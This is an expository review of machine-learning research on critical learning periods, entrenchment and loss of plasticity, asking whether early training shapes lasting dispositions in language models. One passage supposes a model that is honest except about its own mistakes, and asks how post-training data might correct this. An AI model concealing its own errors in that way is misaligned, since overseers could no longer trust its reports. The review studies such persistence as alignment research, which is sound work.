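The critical period nearly disappeared when Kleinman and colleagues first trained the video network to fill in missing patches, with three-quarters of each frame hidden, and only then taught it to name the actions. Mismatched frames early in the first stage did much less harm. Each frame helps the network fill in the other, so it benefits from learning how they relate, and it must also learn details that it could ignore when naming actions. The two training runs also differed in length and learning rate, so the new objective may not explain the whole difference. Still, a language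 model's pretraining is more like filling in patches than naming actions, which is a reason to doubt that the results with labelled images apply to it.

### Early help as well as early harm

If early training is unusually influential, beneficial interventions should also work best early. *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) tested this with regularisation techniques, which keep a network from simply memorising its training images. The techniques were weight decay and data augmentation (randomly cropping and mirroring the images).

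Weight decay and data augmentation could both stop after about 100 of the 200 epochs with no loss in final accuracy. Starting weight decay late, however, reduced accuracy. The network made errors on about 5% of test images with weight decay throughout, and about 7% when it began at epoch 50, even though it then continued for 150 epochs. In another test, Golatkar and colleagues applied weight decay for only 50 epochs. It added 1.92 percentage points of accuracy if it began at the start, 1.39 if it began at epoch 25 and 0.24 if it began at epoch 50. Data augmentation helped about equally at most times, so the early phase matters more for some interventions than for others.

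In a published review of *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (2019), a NeurIPS reviewer raised an objection that applies to much of this research. The weights were still shrinking at the end of the runs in which weight decay began late, so those networks might just have needed more time. The learning rate makes this more plausible, because it also scales the effect of weight decay, and by epoch 50 only about a fifth of the total step size remained. Golatkar and colleagues tried a constant rate of 0.001, but the networks had almost twice the usual error, and the team called the result inconclusive. The reviewer also complained that the two datasets were very similar, and the team responded with further experiments on images of house numbers and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

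Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, wanted to find the end of the critical period during a single training run, so that developers could stop using compute-intensive techniques once they no longer helped. They first found it by brute force, training a network on three randomly altered copies of every CIFAR-10 image up to some epoch and on one copy after that, for all 200 possible switching points. Switching at epoch 24 gave nearly all the benefit of the extra copies.

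To find this point without 200 runs, they tracked how far the weights had turned away from their random starting values. If θ₀ is the list of all the starting weights and θᵢ the list at epoch i, the measure is

1 − (θ₀ · θᵢ) / (‖θ₀‖ ‖θᵢ‖)

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. It rises quickly at first and then levels off. Fukase and colleagues rescaled the curve and declared the period over when its slope fell below 45 degrees, which happened at epoch 24. The learning rate in these runs stayed constant until epoch 100, so here the early phase ended well before the steps got smaller.

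However, Fukase and colleagues define the critical period by when extra data stops helping, and a network could still be vulnerable to blur after that point. They also found that late training can still improve accuracy. They cut the training data to 1% after the critical period, then restored the full augmented data for only the final epoch. That epoch raised accuracy by up to 2 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 11 on CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes.

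### Restarting the learning rate

Pawlak addressed the question that the original fixed-rate control had left open. He repeated the blur experiment with a residual network and found the same pattern, with accuracies about one point lower than in the original. He then made one change, resetting the learning rate to its starting value of 0.1 when the blur ended instead of letting it continue to fall. This almost closed the gap between the blurred networks and the network trained on sharp images throughout.

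Restarting at a higher learning rate improved recovery, while restarting at a rate below what the schedule would have reached by then made things worse. For instance, after 20 or 40 blurred epochs, the normal schedule still had a rate of about 0.05 or 0.03, and dropping to 0.001 widened the gap.

Pawlak also tested a deficit without blur by training networks on only 1,000 sharp images, 2% of the training set, before giving them all 50,000. (Researchers studying loss of plasticity call this warm-starting.) Long training on the small set did more lasting damage than blur. Restarting the learning rate removed that damage completely but, oddly, did not quite remove the smaller damage from blur. This may be because a network trained on a few sharp images has already learned some fine detail, while one trained on blurred images has to learn it from scratch.

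The restart was less successful when the deficit affected only some classes. Pawlak blurred the images of one, two or five of the ten classes during the early epochs and left the others sharp. Afterwards, the networks often mistook images from the classes that had always been sharp for the previously blurred ones. When five classes had been blurred, the networks confused the two groups in both directions, but did not show the same confusion among the five classes that had always been sharp. During the deficit, blur was a clue to the class, which may have reduced the need to learn the features that distinguish the objects.

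Pawlak concludes that selective deficits respond less to changes in the learning rate, but he gives no figures. The finding deserves a follow-up because a selective deficit resembles an unwanted disposition more than general blur does. Overall accuracy can stay high while the errors cluster in a few kinds of case, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss them.

### Blur that does little harm, or even helps

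Other researchers deliberately blur images early in training, partly because human babies also start with blurry vision. Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, present their results as a challenge to the claim that early deficits do irreversible harm. On CIFAR-10, they used strong blur for 13 epochs, weaker blur for 27, and mostly sharp images for the remaining 160, keeping about a fifth blurred so that the network would not forget them. Error on images with unfamiliar corruptions such as noise and frost fell from 25% to 19%.

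On sharp images, though, the error rose by about a third, from 5.2% to 6.9%. Raj and Gandhi accept that the critical-period account holds for accuracy on sharp images but argue that the gain elsewhere outweighs this loss. Their deficit ended at epoch 40, roughly where Achille and colleagues found that serious harm begins, and longer deficits raised the error on sharp images to 9%. Networks that received a fifth of their images blurred throughout training did almost as well on corrupted images and better on sharp ones, so most of the benefit did not depend on blurring early. Twenty epochs of strong blur followed by 180 epochs of sharp images produced an error of 20%, which is hard to reconcile with Achille and colleagues' finding that networks recovered from blur of that length.

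On larger datasets the harm can disappear. In *EfficientTrain*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs and removed fine detail from the images early in training. The network reached 80.3% accuracy without filtering, 80.1% with the strongest filter for the first 150 epochs, and 79.4% with that filter for the first 225. Milder filters did no harm, even over 225 epochs. *FastDINOv2* (2025) describes a network trained without labels for 200 epochs, the first 150 on images at half the normal resolution. It matched the accuracy that normal training took 250 epochs to reach.

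The deficits in these experiments were milder than in the earlier ones, so the results don't refute the earlier findings. Even the strongest filter in *EfficientTrain* left about as much detail as a picture 80 pixels wide, and a network that received only filtered images for all 300 epochs still reached 78.3% accuracy. An 8×8 picture of a frog loses far more of the detail that identifies it. Still, these experiments show that early deprivation need not cause lasting harm, even when it takes up half of training or more.

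In one case, early blur improved the final result. In *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) trained a network on images whose blur was gradually reduced over the first 50 epochs. It became better at sorting objects into more than 500 everyday categories than a network trained on sharp images throughout, but only when the images were grayscale. Blur may direct the network towards shape before it can rely on texture, since coarse outlines are often enough to tell a dog from a fish.

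A network can also lose an ability it acquires early. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) first trained networks on strongly blurred images, then sharpened the images in steps and used only sharp ones for the last 20 of 60 epochs. These networks ended up hardly better at recognising blurred objects than networks trained only on sharp images. Networks that received both kinds throughout handled blur about as well as people do. Early training on blur therefore did not protect the ability from later training, although in other experiments the harm from early blur persisted.

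### How permanent is the harm?

Nobody has shown that the harm is permanent in the sense that no later training could remove it. Achille and colleagues showed that it outlasted 160 epochs of sharp images on a particular learning-rate schedule, and Pawlak removed most of it by changing the learning rate at a single point in that schedule. The small gap that remained after blur might be irreversible, or it might close with a longer run or a second learning-rate restart. The changes inside the two-eyed network could be more durable than the loss of accuracy, but the published experiments with that network did not include a restart.

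The evidence also comes mostly from small networks and from CIFAR-10. The residual network that Pawlak used has about 11 million weights, roughly 600 times fewer than the language models that Tice and colleagues trained, and it sees the same 50,000 pictures more than a hundred times. A language model sees most of its training text about once, so its training has no clear equivalent of "epoch 40".

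The dependence on the learning rate may be the most useful finding to apply to language models. Pawlak's networks failed to recover at the low rates typical of post-training, whereas midtraining often includes a learning-rate restart like his. If language models behave the same way, midtraining would be a better stage than post-training for repairing an early deficit. Experiments on ten classes of photographs can only suggest this. Testing it would require giving a language model the same corrective data at both stages and at several learning rates.

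## Why would early training count for more than later training?

The simplest explanation is that the learning rate falls during training, so early data move the weights further than late data. Pawlak's restart suggests that this accounts for much of the harm from blur. But critical periods also appear in networks that train at a constant rate, so researchers have looked for further causes in what a network learns first and where it stores that information.

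### How much the output depends on the weights

Achille and colleagues looked for an explanation in Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a network's predictions are to small changes in its weights. Suppose a network with weights w gives label y the probability p_w(y|x) when it sees image x. A small change δw in the weights shifts these probabilities by an amount roughly proportional to δwᵀFδw, where F is the Fisher information matrix. F has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it far too large to compute, so they used the sum of its diagonal entries, known as the trace:

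tr(F) = E_x E_{y∼p_w(y|x)} ‖∇_w log p_w(y|x)‖²

To estimate tr(F), one takes an image, draws a label at random from the network's predictions instead of using the correct label, and calculates how steeply the log-probability of the drawn label changes with each weight. One then squares these slopes, adds them up, and averages the totals over many images. A weight with low Fisher information can change or be removed with little effect on the output, so Achille and colleagues treat tr(F) as a measure of how strong the network's working connections are.

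During training, tr(F) rises sharply in the first epochs, then falls once accuracy starts to level off, even though accuracy keeps improving slowly. Achille and colleagues compare the fall to the pruning of synapses in the developing brain, and think the network is discarding redundant detail.

Tr(F) may also fall simply because the network becomes more confident, whether or not it has discarded anything. For a network with a single weight w that gives a label the probability p = σ(wx), where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, tr(F) is x²p(1 − p). With x = 1, this is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure.

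The rise and fall of tr(F) closely matched how sensitive networks were to a short spell of blur at different points in training. Achille and colleagues fit one curve to the other using a simple exponential, but the match is still striking because the two measurements come from different networks. They computed tr(F) while training a network that never saw a blurred image, and measured sensitivity from the final accuracy of networks that did.

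They also measured Fisher information layer by layer. In a network that trained only on sharp images, most of it was in the middle layers, which handle features of intermediate size. Blur destroys those features, and a network that trained on blurred images for 100 epochs relied on its top layers instead, even after the images became sharp. When the blur ended earlier, Fisher information moved back from the top layers to the middle ones, and the lasting harm was smaller. Upside-down images, which cause no critical period, left the distribution across layers unchanged.

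Fisher information also approximates the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Achille and colleagues therefore suggest that a network passes through a narrow, sharply curved bottleneck early in training and then enters a broad valley, and that it is trapped in the wrong valley if the data then changes. They acknowledge that simple versions of this picture do not easily explain why final accuracy declined smoothly as the blur lasted longer. If blur drew networks towards one bad solution, each network should either escape or fail badly.

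### A marker or a cause?

Other experiments make it hard to see tr(F) as the cause of critical periods. In the blur experiments, the damaged networks had higher Fisher information than the healthy ones. Golatkar and colleagues found the opposite with weight decay, which raised both the peak of tr(F) and accuracy. Across their networks, final accuracy had a correlation of 0.92 with the peak of tr(F) but only 0.29 with its value at the end of training. Final accuracy had a slightly higher correlation, 0.96, with the learning rate divided by the squared size of the weights, averaged over the first 100 epochs. Weight decay shrinks the weights. This makes each step larger relative to the weights, which could explain the benefit without any role for Fisher information.

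Golatkar and colleagues also found that when they switched weight decay on or off late in training, the weights kept moving and the networks reached different final solutions, but accuracy hardly changed. The networks were therefore not stuck at a single point, although they may have been confined to a region of similarly good or similarly bad solutions.

The best evidence that tr(F) has an effect of its own comes from *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2020), which reports experiments that changed tr(F) directly. The researchers first showed that training with too small a learning rate makes tr(F) rise sharply early on and leads to poor accuracy on new images. They then added a penalty on tr(F) to the loss. A simple network on CIFAR-10 reached 76.9% accuracy at the best learning rate and 71.3% at a much smaller one. With the penalty, it reached 79.7% at the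 smaller rate. The penalty made up for the lost accuracy only when it started early in training.

In another test, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained two networks for 20 epochs, one with strong regularisation and one with weak. They then made eight copies of each and trained all sixteen in the same way, with weak regularisation. The copies of the network with low early tr(F) ended up in flatter parts of the loss surface, so the difference in the first 20 epochs had a lasting effect.

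The penalty may still work in some other way. It slows the memorisation of wrongly labelled images more than it slows ordinary learning. When a quarter of the labels in CIFAR-100 were random, the penalty raised one network's accuracy from 42% to 60%. Perhaps it helps because the network learns general patterns before it starts memorising exceptions, and a low tr(F) merely accompanies this.

Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found a case where higher tr(F) early in training accompanied better results. They first trained only the top layers of a network, then unfroze the lower layers in turn. This raised tr(F) at the start of training, yet accuracy rose from 33% to 54% on corrupted images of digits (with a spread of about 10 points between runs) and from 72.4% to 73.6% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They used tr(F)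 to decide when to unfreeze the layers, which usually worked better than choosing the time at random. Liu and Gurevych conclude that tr(F) can indicate when to end an early intervention, but not how well the network will eventually perform.

High early tr(F) is therefore associated with worse results under blur or a small learning rate, but with better results under weight decay or gradual unfreezing of layers. This suggests that high tr(F) marks a period when the network is changing quickly and many kinds of interference have large effects, but does not explain why those effects last.

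### A head start for one pathway

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) gives a more complete explanation for a much simpler system. Each layer of a deep linear network only multiplies its input by a matrix. Stacking these layers doesn't let the network compute anything new, because a product of matrices is another matrix, but it changes how the network learns.

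Their network has two pathways, a and b, which receive the same input and whose outputs are added together. Consider a single feature, meaning an association between some pattern in the input and some pattern in the output, with true strength S. Suppose that each pathway has D layers and that its weight for this feature is the same number w in every layer. The pathway's strength is then K = w^D, and the loss is ½(S − K_a − K_b)². Gradient descent in very small steps changes each weight in pathway a at the rate

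dw/dt = w^(D−1) · (S − K_a − K_b)

By the chain rule, dK_a/dt = D · w^(D−1) · dw/dt. Substituting the line above and writing w in terms of K_a gives

dK_a/dt = D · K_a^(2−2/D) · (S − K_a − K_b)

and likewise for b. The last factor is the remaining error, which both pathways share. The factor before it depends on the pathway's own strength. With one layer the exponent is zero, so both pathways learn at the same speed. With two or more layers, the stronger pathway learns faster.

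Suppose S is 10 and both pathways start at 0.01. If nothing interferes, each ends at 5. Now suppose pathway b is frozen until a reaches 1, and then both learn until the error is gone.

With one layer, the remaining 8.99 is split equally and b ends at about 4.5. The early freeze has cost it little.

With two layers, each pathway grows in proportion to its own strength, so the ratio between them stays fixed. It is 100 to 1 from when b is released until the end, when b has reached only 0.10.

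With three layers, dividing one pathway's equation by the other's shows that K_b^(−1/3) − K_a^(−1/3) stays constant. At the release it equals 4.64 − 1 = 3.64, so when the two strengths add up to 10, b reaches a final strength of only 0.014, barely more than it had at the start.

| Layers in each pathway | Final strength of a | Final strength of b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
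| 2 | 9.90 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 3 | 9.986 | 0.014 | 10 |

Freezing a pathway after both have reached 5 changes nothing, because there is no error left for either to learn from. Freezing it partway through training has an intermediate effect. For example, if b stops at 2 while a grows from 2 to 4, and b then resumes learning, a two-layer b ends at 3.3 instead of 5.

This is a critical period by definition, because the same interference has a lasting effect early in training and none late. In biological terms, it is entrenchment without maturation, since the model's learning rate never falls and pathway b never loses its ability to learn. Pathway b stays weak because pathway a removes most of the error before b can learn from it.

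More training would not help b either. If the true strength of the feature later doubled to 20, both pathways would grow again, but a two-layer b would grow only from 0.10 to 0.20.

The total in the table is 10 in every row, so the network gives the same output whichever pathway learns the feature, and no test of its behaviour could tell the three cases apart or detect the freeze. The model therefore explains where a network stores a feature and is evidence for a lasting internal trace, but it is not evidence that a skill is damaged or that a disposition persists. The difference would show only if something later treated the pathways unequally. For example, if pathway a were removed, a network with three layers would lose almost all of the feature, while one that had developed normally would lose half.

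Kleinman and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training linear networks with four layers in each pathway and several features to learn. Such networks learn strong features before weak ones. When pathway b was frozen for the first 150 epochs, pathway a took over every feature. When the freeze began at epoch 400, a took over only the weaker features, which neither pathway had learned yet, and the two continued to share the stronger ones equally. A freeze starting at epoch 750 had a negligible effect. Networks with common non-linear functions between their layers behaved similarly.

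They also recreated Guillery's experiment, in which damage to part of the open eye's retina spared the matching cells of the closed eye. They froze pathway b for 200 epochs and permanently removed one feature from pathway a. Pathway b later learned only that feature, as competition would predict.

The freeze at epoch 400 suggests that each feature has its own critical period, which ends when the network has learned that feature. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) presents a similar view, based on experiments on the order of training data. Its network settled on the main frequency of its eventual solution within three epochs, but it had only one representation to learn. The paper predicts that a feature that starts to form midway through training would be most open to influence at that point. If so, "early" means early in learning a particular feature, and a feature that a language model first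 learns in post-training would have its critical period then.

### When later data removes the effect

Kleinman and colleagues used matrix completion to study what a network gets right or wrong. Matrix completion means filling in a table when only some of its entries are known. For example, the task might be to predict how viewers would rate films they have not seen. This is possible only if the table has a simple structure. The table's rank measures this simplicity by counting the independent patterns that add up to the whole table. If ratings depended only on how much each viewer liked comedy and how funny each film was, the rank would be 1.

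The tables had 100 rows and 100 columns, and the network learned from 2,000 of the 10,000 entries. It represented the table as a product of three matrices, W = W₃W₂W₁, and trained at a constant learning rate. When the weights start small, strong patterns grow quickly and weak ones hardly grow at all, for the same reason that the stronger pathway came to dominate in the earlier case. The network therefore tends to find a table of low rank. On a table of rank 5, the average squared error was 0.0001 with three matrices, 0.053 with two, and 0.795 with a single matrix, which cannot learn anything about the missing entries.

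Kleinman and colleagues then trained the network on a table of rank 10 before switching to the table of rank 5 for another 30,000 epochs. If the switch came early, up to about epoch 10,000, the network found a low-rank solution and predicted the missing entries well. If the switch came after the network had learned many of the first table's patterns, it retained some of them. It still fitted the 2,000 known entries of the new table, but its predictions for the other 8,000 were worse. Training first on a table of rank 2 or 5 did no harm.

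When the network was given more of the table, with 3,000 or 4,000 known entries, the length of the earlier training made no difference. At 4,000, the network ended with exactly five patterns no matter how late the switch came.

A rough count may explain why the change came between 2,000 and 3,000 entries. Specifying a table of this size with rank r takes r(200 − r) independent numbers. The five new patterns alone have rank 5 and take 975 numbers, while a mixture of them with the ten old patterns has rank 15 and takes 2,775. With only 2,000 known entries, many such mixtures can match them all. With 3,000, there are more constraints than free numbers, and a mixture will generally not fit. The count is only a heuristic, since gradient descent may not find every solution that exists, but it agrees with the experiment.

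Early training mattered when several solutions fitted the later data equally well, because the network settled on one close to where it already was. Once the later data allowed only the correct solution, the network's history no longer affected the result. Additional information removed the effect, whereas 30,000 further epochs on the same 2,000 entries did not.

Early data can do harm even when it is correct. In another experiment, the network first trained on 1,000 known entries of a table and then on a larger set from the same table. A long first stage raised the final error when the larger set had 1,250 or 1,500 entries, but not when it had many more. Similarly, Pawlak's networks performed worse after starting with only 1,000 sharp images, though in that case a learning-rate restart was enough to remove the damage.

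The matrix experiments are weaker evidence for a critical period than the pathway experiments. The first task always came at the beginning and only its length varied, so the experiments included no comparison with an equally long interruption later.

They are still closer to the question about dispositions, because they concern what a system does in cases its later training did not cover. If language models behave the same way, early tendencies should survive mainly where post-training leaves several ways of behaving open. Suppose developers train a model on thousands of honest answers about cooking and history. Those examples fit both a model that is honest about everything and one that is honest except about its own mistakes, and pretraining might determine which one results. A few hundred honest answers about its own mistakes could then do more to make the model honest about them than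 another million about cooking. This is an inference from tables of random numbers, so it needs direct tests on language models.

### A model from statistical physics

Linear networks leave out much of what makes real networks useful. In *A Minimal and Flexible Model for Investigating Critical Learning Periods*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024) use a method from statistical physics to analyze a simple non-linear network. A fixed "teacher" network labels random inputs, and a "student" network learns to reproduce the labels. When the inputs have very many dimensions, a set of differential equations describes the student's average error exactly.

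To imitate a deficit, they first gave the student a distorted teacher with weights

W̃ = γW* + √(1 − γ²) · Z

where W* stands for the true teacher's weights, Z for random noise and γ for the similarity between the two teachers. Even with γ at 0.95, a million steps with the distorted teacher did lasting harm. After four million further steps with the true teacher, the student still had a higher error than one that had learned from the true teacher alone for four million steps.

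Lee and colleagues attribute the effect of the early deficit to saddle points, where the loss is almost flat although better solutions exist nearby. Near a saddle point, several of the student's units compute nearly the same thing, and learning is slow until they specialise. If they are right, the early deficit greatly delays learning but does not necessarily prevent it, and a longer run might have closed the gap.

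In a second version, Lee and colleagues froze some of the student's units for a time. If the freeze lasted long enough, those units never became active after being unfrozen, which in effect made the network permanently smaller. But with enough random noise in the labels, the units did eventually activate. This is consistent with the explanation from linear networks, since noisy labels leave an error that the unused units can reduce. They describe these results as preliminary and have published them only as a short conference abstract.

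### The first few hundred steps

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, followed a small residual network through its first ten epochs on CIFAR-10, or 4,000 updates. For about the first ten updates, the gradients were very large and the weights changed rapidly. Accuracy then rose quickly until about update 500, after which the same trends continued more slowly. The network reached 55% accuracy after one epoch and nearly 80% after five, compared with 91.5% at the end of training.

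To find out whether these first updates were important, Frankle and colleagues trained the network fully, deleted the smallest weights, reset the others to their values from earlier in training and trained again. With 17% of its weights left, the network matched the full network's accuracy if they were reset to their values at update 500, but not if they were reset to their random starting values. Resetting them to a point later than update 2,000 brought almost no further benefit. Shuffling the weights within each layer destroyed the benefit, so the first 500 updates had done more than give the weights a better range of sizes.

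Training on blurred images could prepare the network in much the same way, as could training it to tell which way up a picture was, without any other labels. But each took 40 epochs to do what ordinary training did in 1.25. Random labels didn't work. Forty epochs of blur helped here, while a similar period caused lasting harm in the experiments of Achille and colleagues, but the tests were different. Frankle and colleagues tested whether blur was better preparation than random weights for a heavily pruned network, not whether it was as good as sharp images for a complete one. They also note that critical periods last far longer than the phase they studied.

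Researchers do not agree on how long the "early phase" lasts. *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance* (2025) lists published estimates of 10 to 20 epochs in one study of CIFAR-10, 25 to 100 epochs in another, and 30% to 50% of the whole run for a language model. The studies measured different things, so their early phases need not have a common cause.

### When the outcome becomes settled

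One can picture the loss as a landscape in which each setting of the weights is a location and its loss is the height. Training moves the network downhill. According to many explanations of critical periods, the network enters one basin early and cannot easily leave it.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, devised a way to test when a network has chosen its basin. They trained a network up to some step, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. Then they moved in a straight line from one set of final weights to the other, measuring the error along the way. If W₁ and W₂ are the final weights, the points on this line are

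αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂,  for α between 0 and 1

If the error rises in between, a ridge separates the two networks. If it stays flat, they are in the same basin.

Copies made at the very start of training nearly always ended in different basins, and at some points on the line between their weights, the network did no better than random guessing. But the basin was settled early in training. Copies ended in the same basin if they were made after 3% of training for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, or after 20% for a larger one on ImageNet.

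A falling learning rate does not explain this result. Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test after resetting the learning-rate schedule to its beginning and giving both copies a full-length run, and the outcome was settled at the same point as before. This is consistent with Pawlak's finding that a restart repairs most of the damage from blur. Switching from blurred to sharp images changes the loss landscape, whereas Frankle's two copies kept training on the same images and differed only in their order, so nothing in the data would move them towards another basin.

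In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two identical copies of a network, altered one slightly and then trained both in exactly the same way, with the data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies into different basins. The same change soon stopped having this effect, though a larger one could still separate them.

This extreme sensitivity at the start can change which solution a network reaches without changing its behaviour, so it is not by itself evidence of a critical period. Two networks in different basins often perform equally well, and one may even be the other with its neurons in a different order.

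Longer training also does not always settle a network more firmly into one basin. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random weights. But for some language models, longer pretraining made fine-tuning less stable, so small changes to the weights were more likely to lead to different basins.

### Simplicity, fit and temperature

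Singular learning theory is a mathematical account of how learning systems choose between solutions of different complexity. As *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) explains, researchers who apply it to neural networks treat training as an idealised form of Bayesian inference, in which a solution's appeal depends both on how well it fits the data and on how simple it is. One can express the trade-off as a free energy, which the preferred region of solutions minimises:

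free energy = nβL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L the average loss, and β the inverse temperature, which is low when training is noisy. The local learning coefficient λ measures complexity. It is small when the weights can vary in many directions without affecting the loss.

For example, take 50,000 images and two regions, where the second has a loss lower by 0.001 but a λ higher by 10. With β at 1, the better fit counts for 50 units in the second region's favor and the extra complexity counts for 10 × log 50,000, or about 108, against it, so the simpler region is favored. With β at 3, the better fit counts for 150 and the second region is favored. A learner can thus move through increasingly complex solutions, with fairly sudden transitions between them.

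This explanation of critical periods also requires that the network can get stuck, because an ideal Bayesian learner draws the same conclusion from the same data in any order and so has no critical periods. In the proposed explanation, a network early in training is "hot" enough to cross between a region suited to blurred images and one suited to sharp images. It cools as training continues and eventually stays in whichever region it occupies. Smaller batches make training noisier, so they should keep the network hot and postpone the end of the critical period. Halving the batch size did postpone it in the blur experiment described earlier.

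That is fairly weak support, because many other theories would predict that noisier training makes it easier to escape a bad solution. The more distinctive prediction concerned λ, but its estimated value only loosely indicated when the critical period ended. A single transition between two regions would also produce a sharp cut-off, but the measured decline in accuracy was smooth. Many small transitions blending together could explain the smooth decline, but nobody has yet shown this for blurred images.

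The theory also does not imply that the earliest data always matters most. According to *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, a training example's influence can rise and fall several times as the network passes from one stage of training to the next. An example with little effect at the start might have a large effect much later, when the network is about to learn the pattern it belongs to.

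## Do networks become worse at learning as training goes on?

Early data could also keep its influence because the network loses plasticity, meaning that it later becomes bad at learning anything. This is different from the persistence of particular early content. Suppose a network learns to recognise birds, then cars, then flowers. If it has lost plasticity, it learns flowers slowly, and would have been just as slow if it had learned cars before birds. If early content persists, the order matters, and a network that began with birds might still rely on detecting wings and beaks when it classifies other things.

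Loss of plasticity also doesn't protect only what a network learned early. If it sets in nine-tenths of the way through training, it protects what the network learned just before that point too.

### Warm starts

In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) tested a way to avoid retraining a network from random weights whenever new data arrive. They trained an 18-layer residual network on a random half of their CIFAR-10 training images until it stopped improving, then continued training it on all of them. For comparison, they trained a second network from random weights on all the images.

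Both networks fitted the training images perfectly, but the warm-started one did worse on new images. With plain gradient descent it reached 51.7% accuracy, against 56.2% for the fresh network, and with Adam it reached 74.4% against 78.0%. The gap with Adam was larger on CIFAR-100, at 35.0% against 41.4%. All the figures are low because these runs used a small fixed learning rate and no data augmentation. Even a few epochs of training on the half-sized dataset reduced the network's later accuracy on new images.

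The first half of the images came from the same collection as the rest, so it was not misleading. The warm-started network still learned to fit every new image, but it lost some of its ability to generalise from them. Researchers use "plasticity" for both abilities, which can make their results look more contradictory than they are.

Ash and Adams also tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones but took about as long to train. Their final weights had little relation to their starting weights, so they had caught up by losing what they had learned in the first stage. Pawlak's learning-rate restart, which also removed the damage from a small first dataset, may work the same way.

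A cheaper remedy, called shrink and perturb, changes every weight θ just before the new data arrive:

θ ← λθ + p

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and p is a small amount of random noise. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident but mostly preserves which answer it ranks highest. The network then trains faster than a newly initialised one and generalises about as well.

### Primacy bias in reinforcement learning

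In reinforcement learning, a network (the agent) learns from the results of its own actions, so bad early learning can also spoil its later data. Many agents also store their experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly, so the oldest experience has the most chances to influence them. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) called the result primacy bias, an excessive influence of early training data on the final network.

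Their most extreme example was a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. The agent collected 100 data points, made 100,000 updates on them and then trained normally. It had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

The researchers tested whether poor data could explain this failure, since a robot that keeps falling over gathers little experience of running. They used a less extreme agent, which had failed because it made nine updates per step instead of one. When they gave its stored experience to a new agent with random weights, the new agent quickly approached the best possible performance. The failed agent's data were therefore good enough, but it had been unable to learn from them.

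To remedy this, Nikishin and colleagues reset the agent's last few layers to random weights at regular intervals, or the whole network for one algorithm that used a small one, while keeping the replay buffer. Typical scores rose by 26% on a set of 26 Atari games, and by 31% and 34% for two algorithms that control simulated robots. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps. Emptying the buffer as well harmed performance severely.

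These experiments don't show what the resets removed. The old weights might have encoded habits specific to the first 100 data points, or the heavy early training might have left the network unable to learn from anything. One could test this by priming several agents on different data and checking whether they fail in different ways. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that researchers now explain the problem less by overfitting to early data and more by measurable changes in the network, such as inactive units and growing weights.

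### Two thousand tasks in a row

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration of a general decline. They turned ImageNet into a long series of tasks, each requiring a network to distinguish two classes, such as cats and houses. They trained the network on 1,200 images for 250 epochs, tested it on 200 others and then moved on to another pair of classes. The tasks were equally hard on average, so falling accuracy would mean that the network was getting worse at learning.

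On early tasks, networks reached up to 88% accuracy. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network or worse, whatever the learning rate. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89% to 77%. Performance often improved over the first tasks before it declined, so someone running a short experiment could have concluded that practice helps.

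In another experiment, a residual network started with five classes from CIFAR-100 and received five more at a time, while continuing to train on the old ones. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it fell behind, and by 100 classes it was 5% less accurate. The learning rate returned to its full value whenever new classes arrived, so resetting it does not always prevent the decline.

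Dohare and colleagues also found no correlation between when they introduced a class and how accurately the network recognised it. The network had become worse at learning without any lasting bias towards its earliest data.

The decline can be much more severe. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant to walk using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that developers also use to train language models on human feedback. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the ant failed every time. The task had not changed, but the data the ant received kept changing with its behaviour.

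### What goes wrong inside the network

Many units output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the sum becomes negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. The gradient for its incoming weights is then also zero, so ordinary training cannot revive it. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) observed this after a sudden change of task. A network that is confidently wrong must first become less confident, and the large updates that achieve this make some units' sums negative for all inputs. Other units become active for every input, so they only pass on a weighted sum and add no non-linearity.

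The harm depended on how abrupt the change was. Lyle and colleagues randomly relabelled CIFAR-10 images. They kept the total number of labels replaced the same but varied the share replaced at a time from 1% to 100%. Replacing 1% at a time did hardly any harm, while replacing them all at once did a lot.

Another cause is that weights grow during training. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) recounts one explanation, that Adam limits how far a weight can move in one step, so large weights take longer to change. If each step is at most about 0.001, moving a weight from 0.1 to -0.1 takes at least 200 steps, and moving one from 10 to -10 takes at least 20,000.

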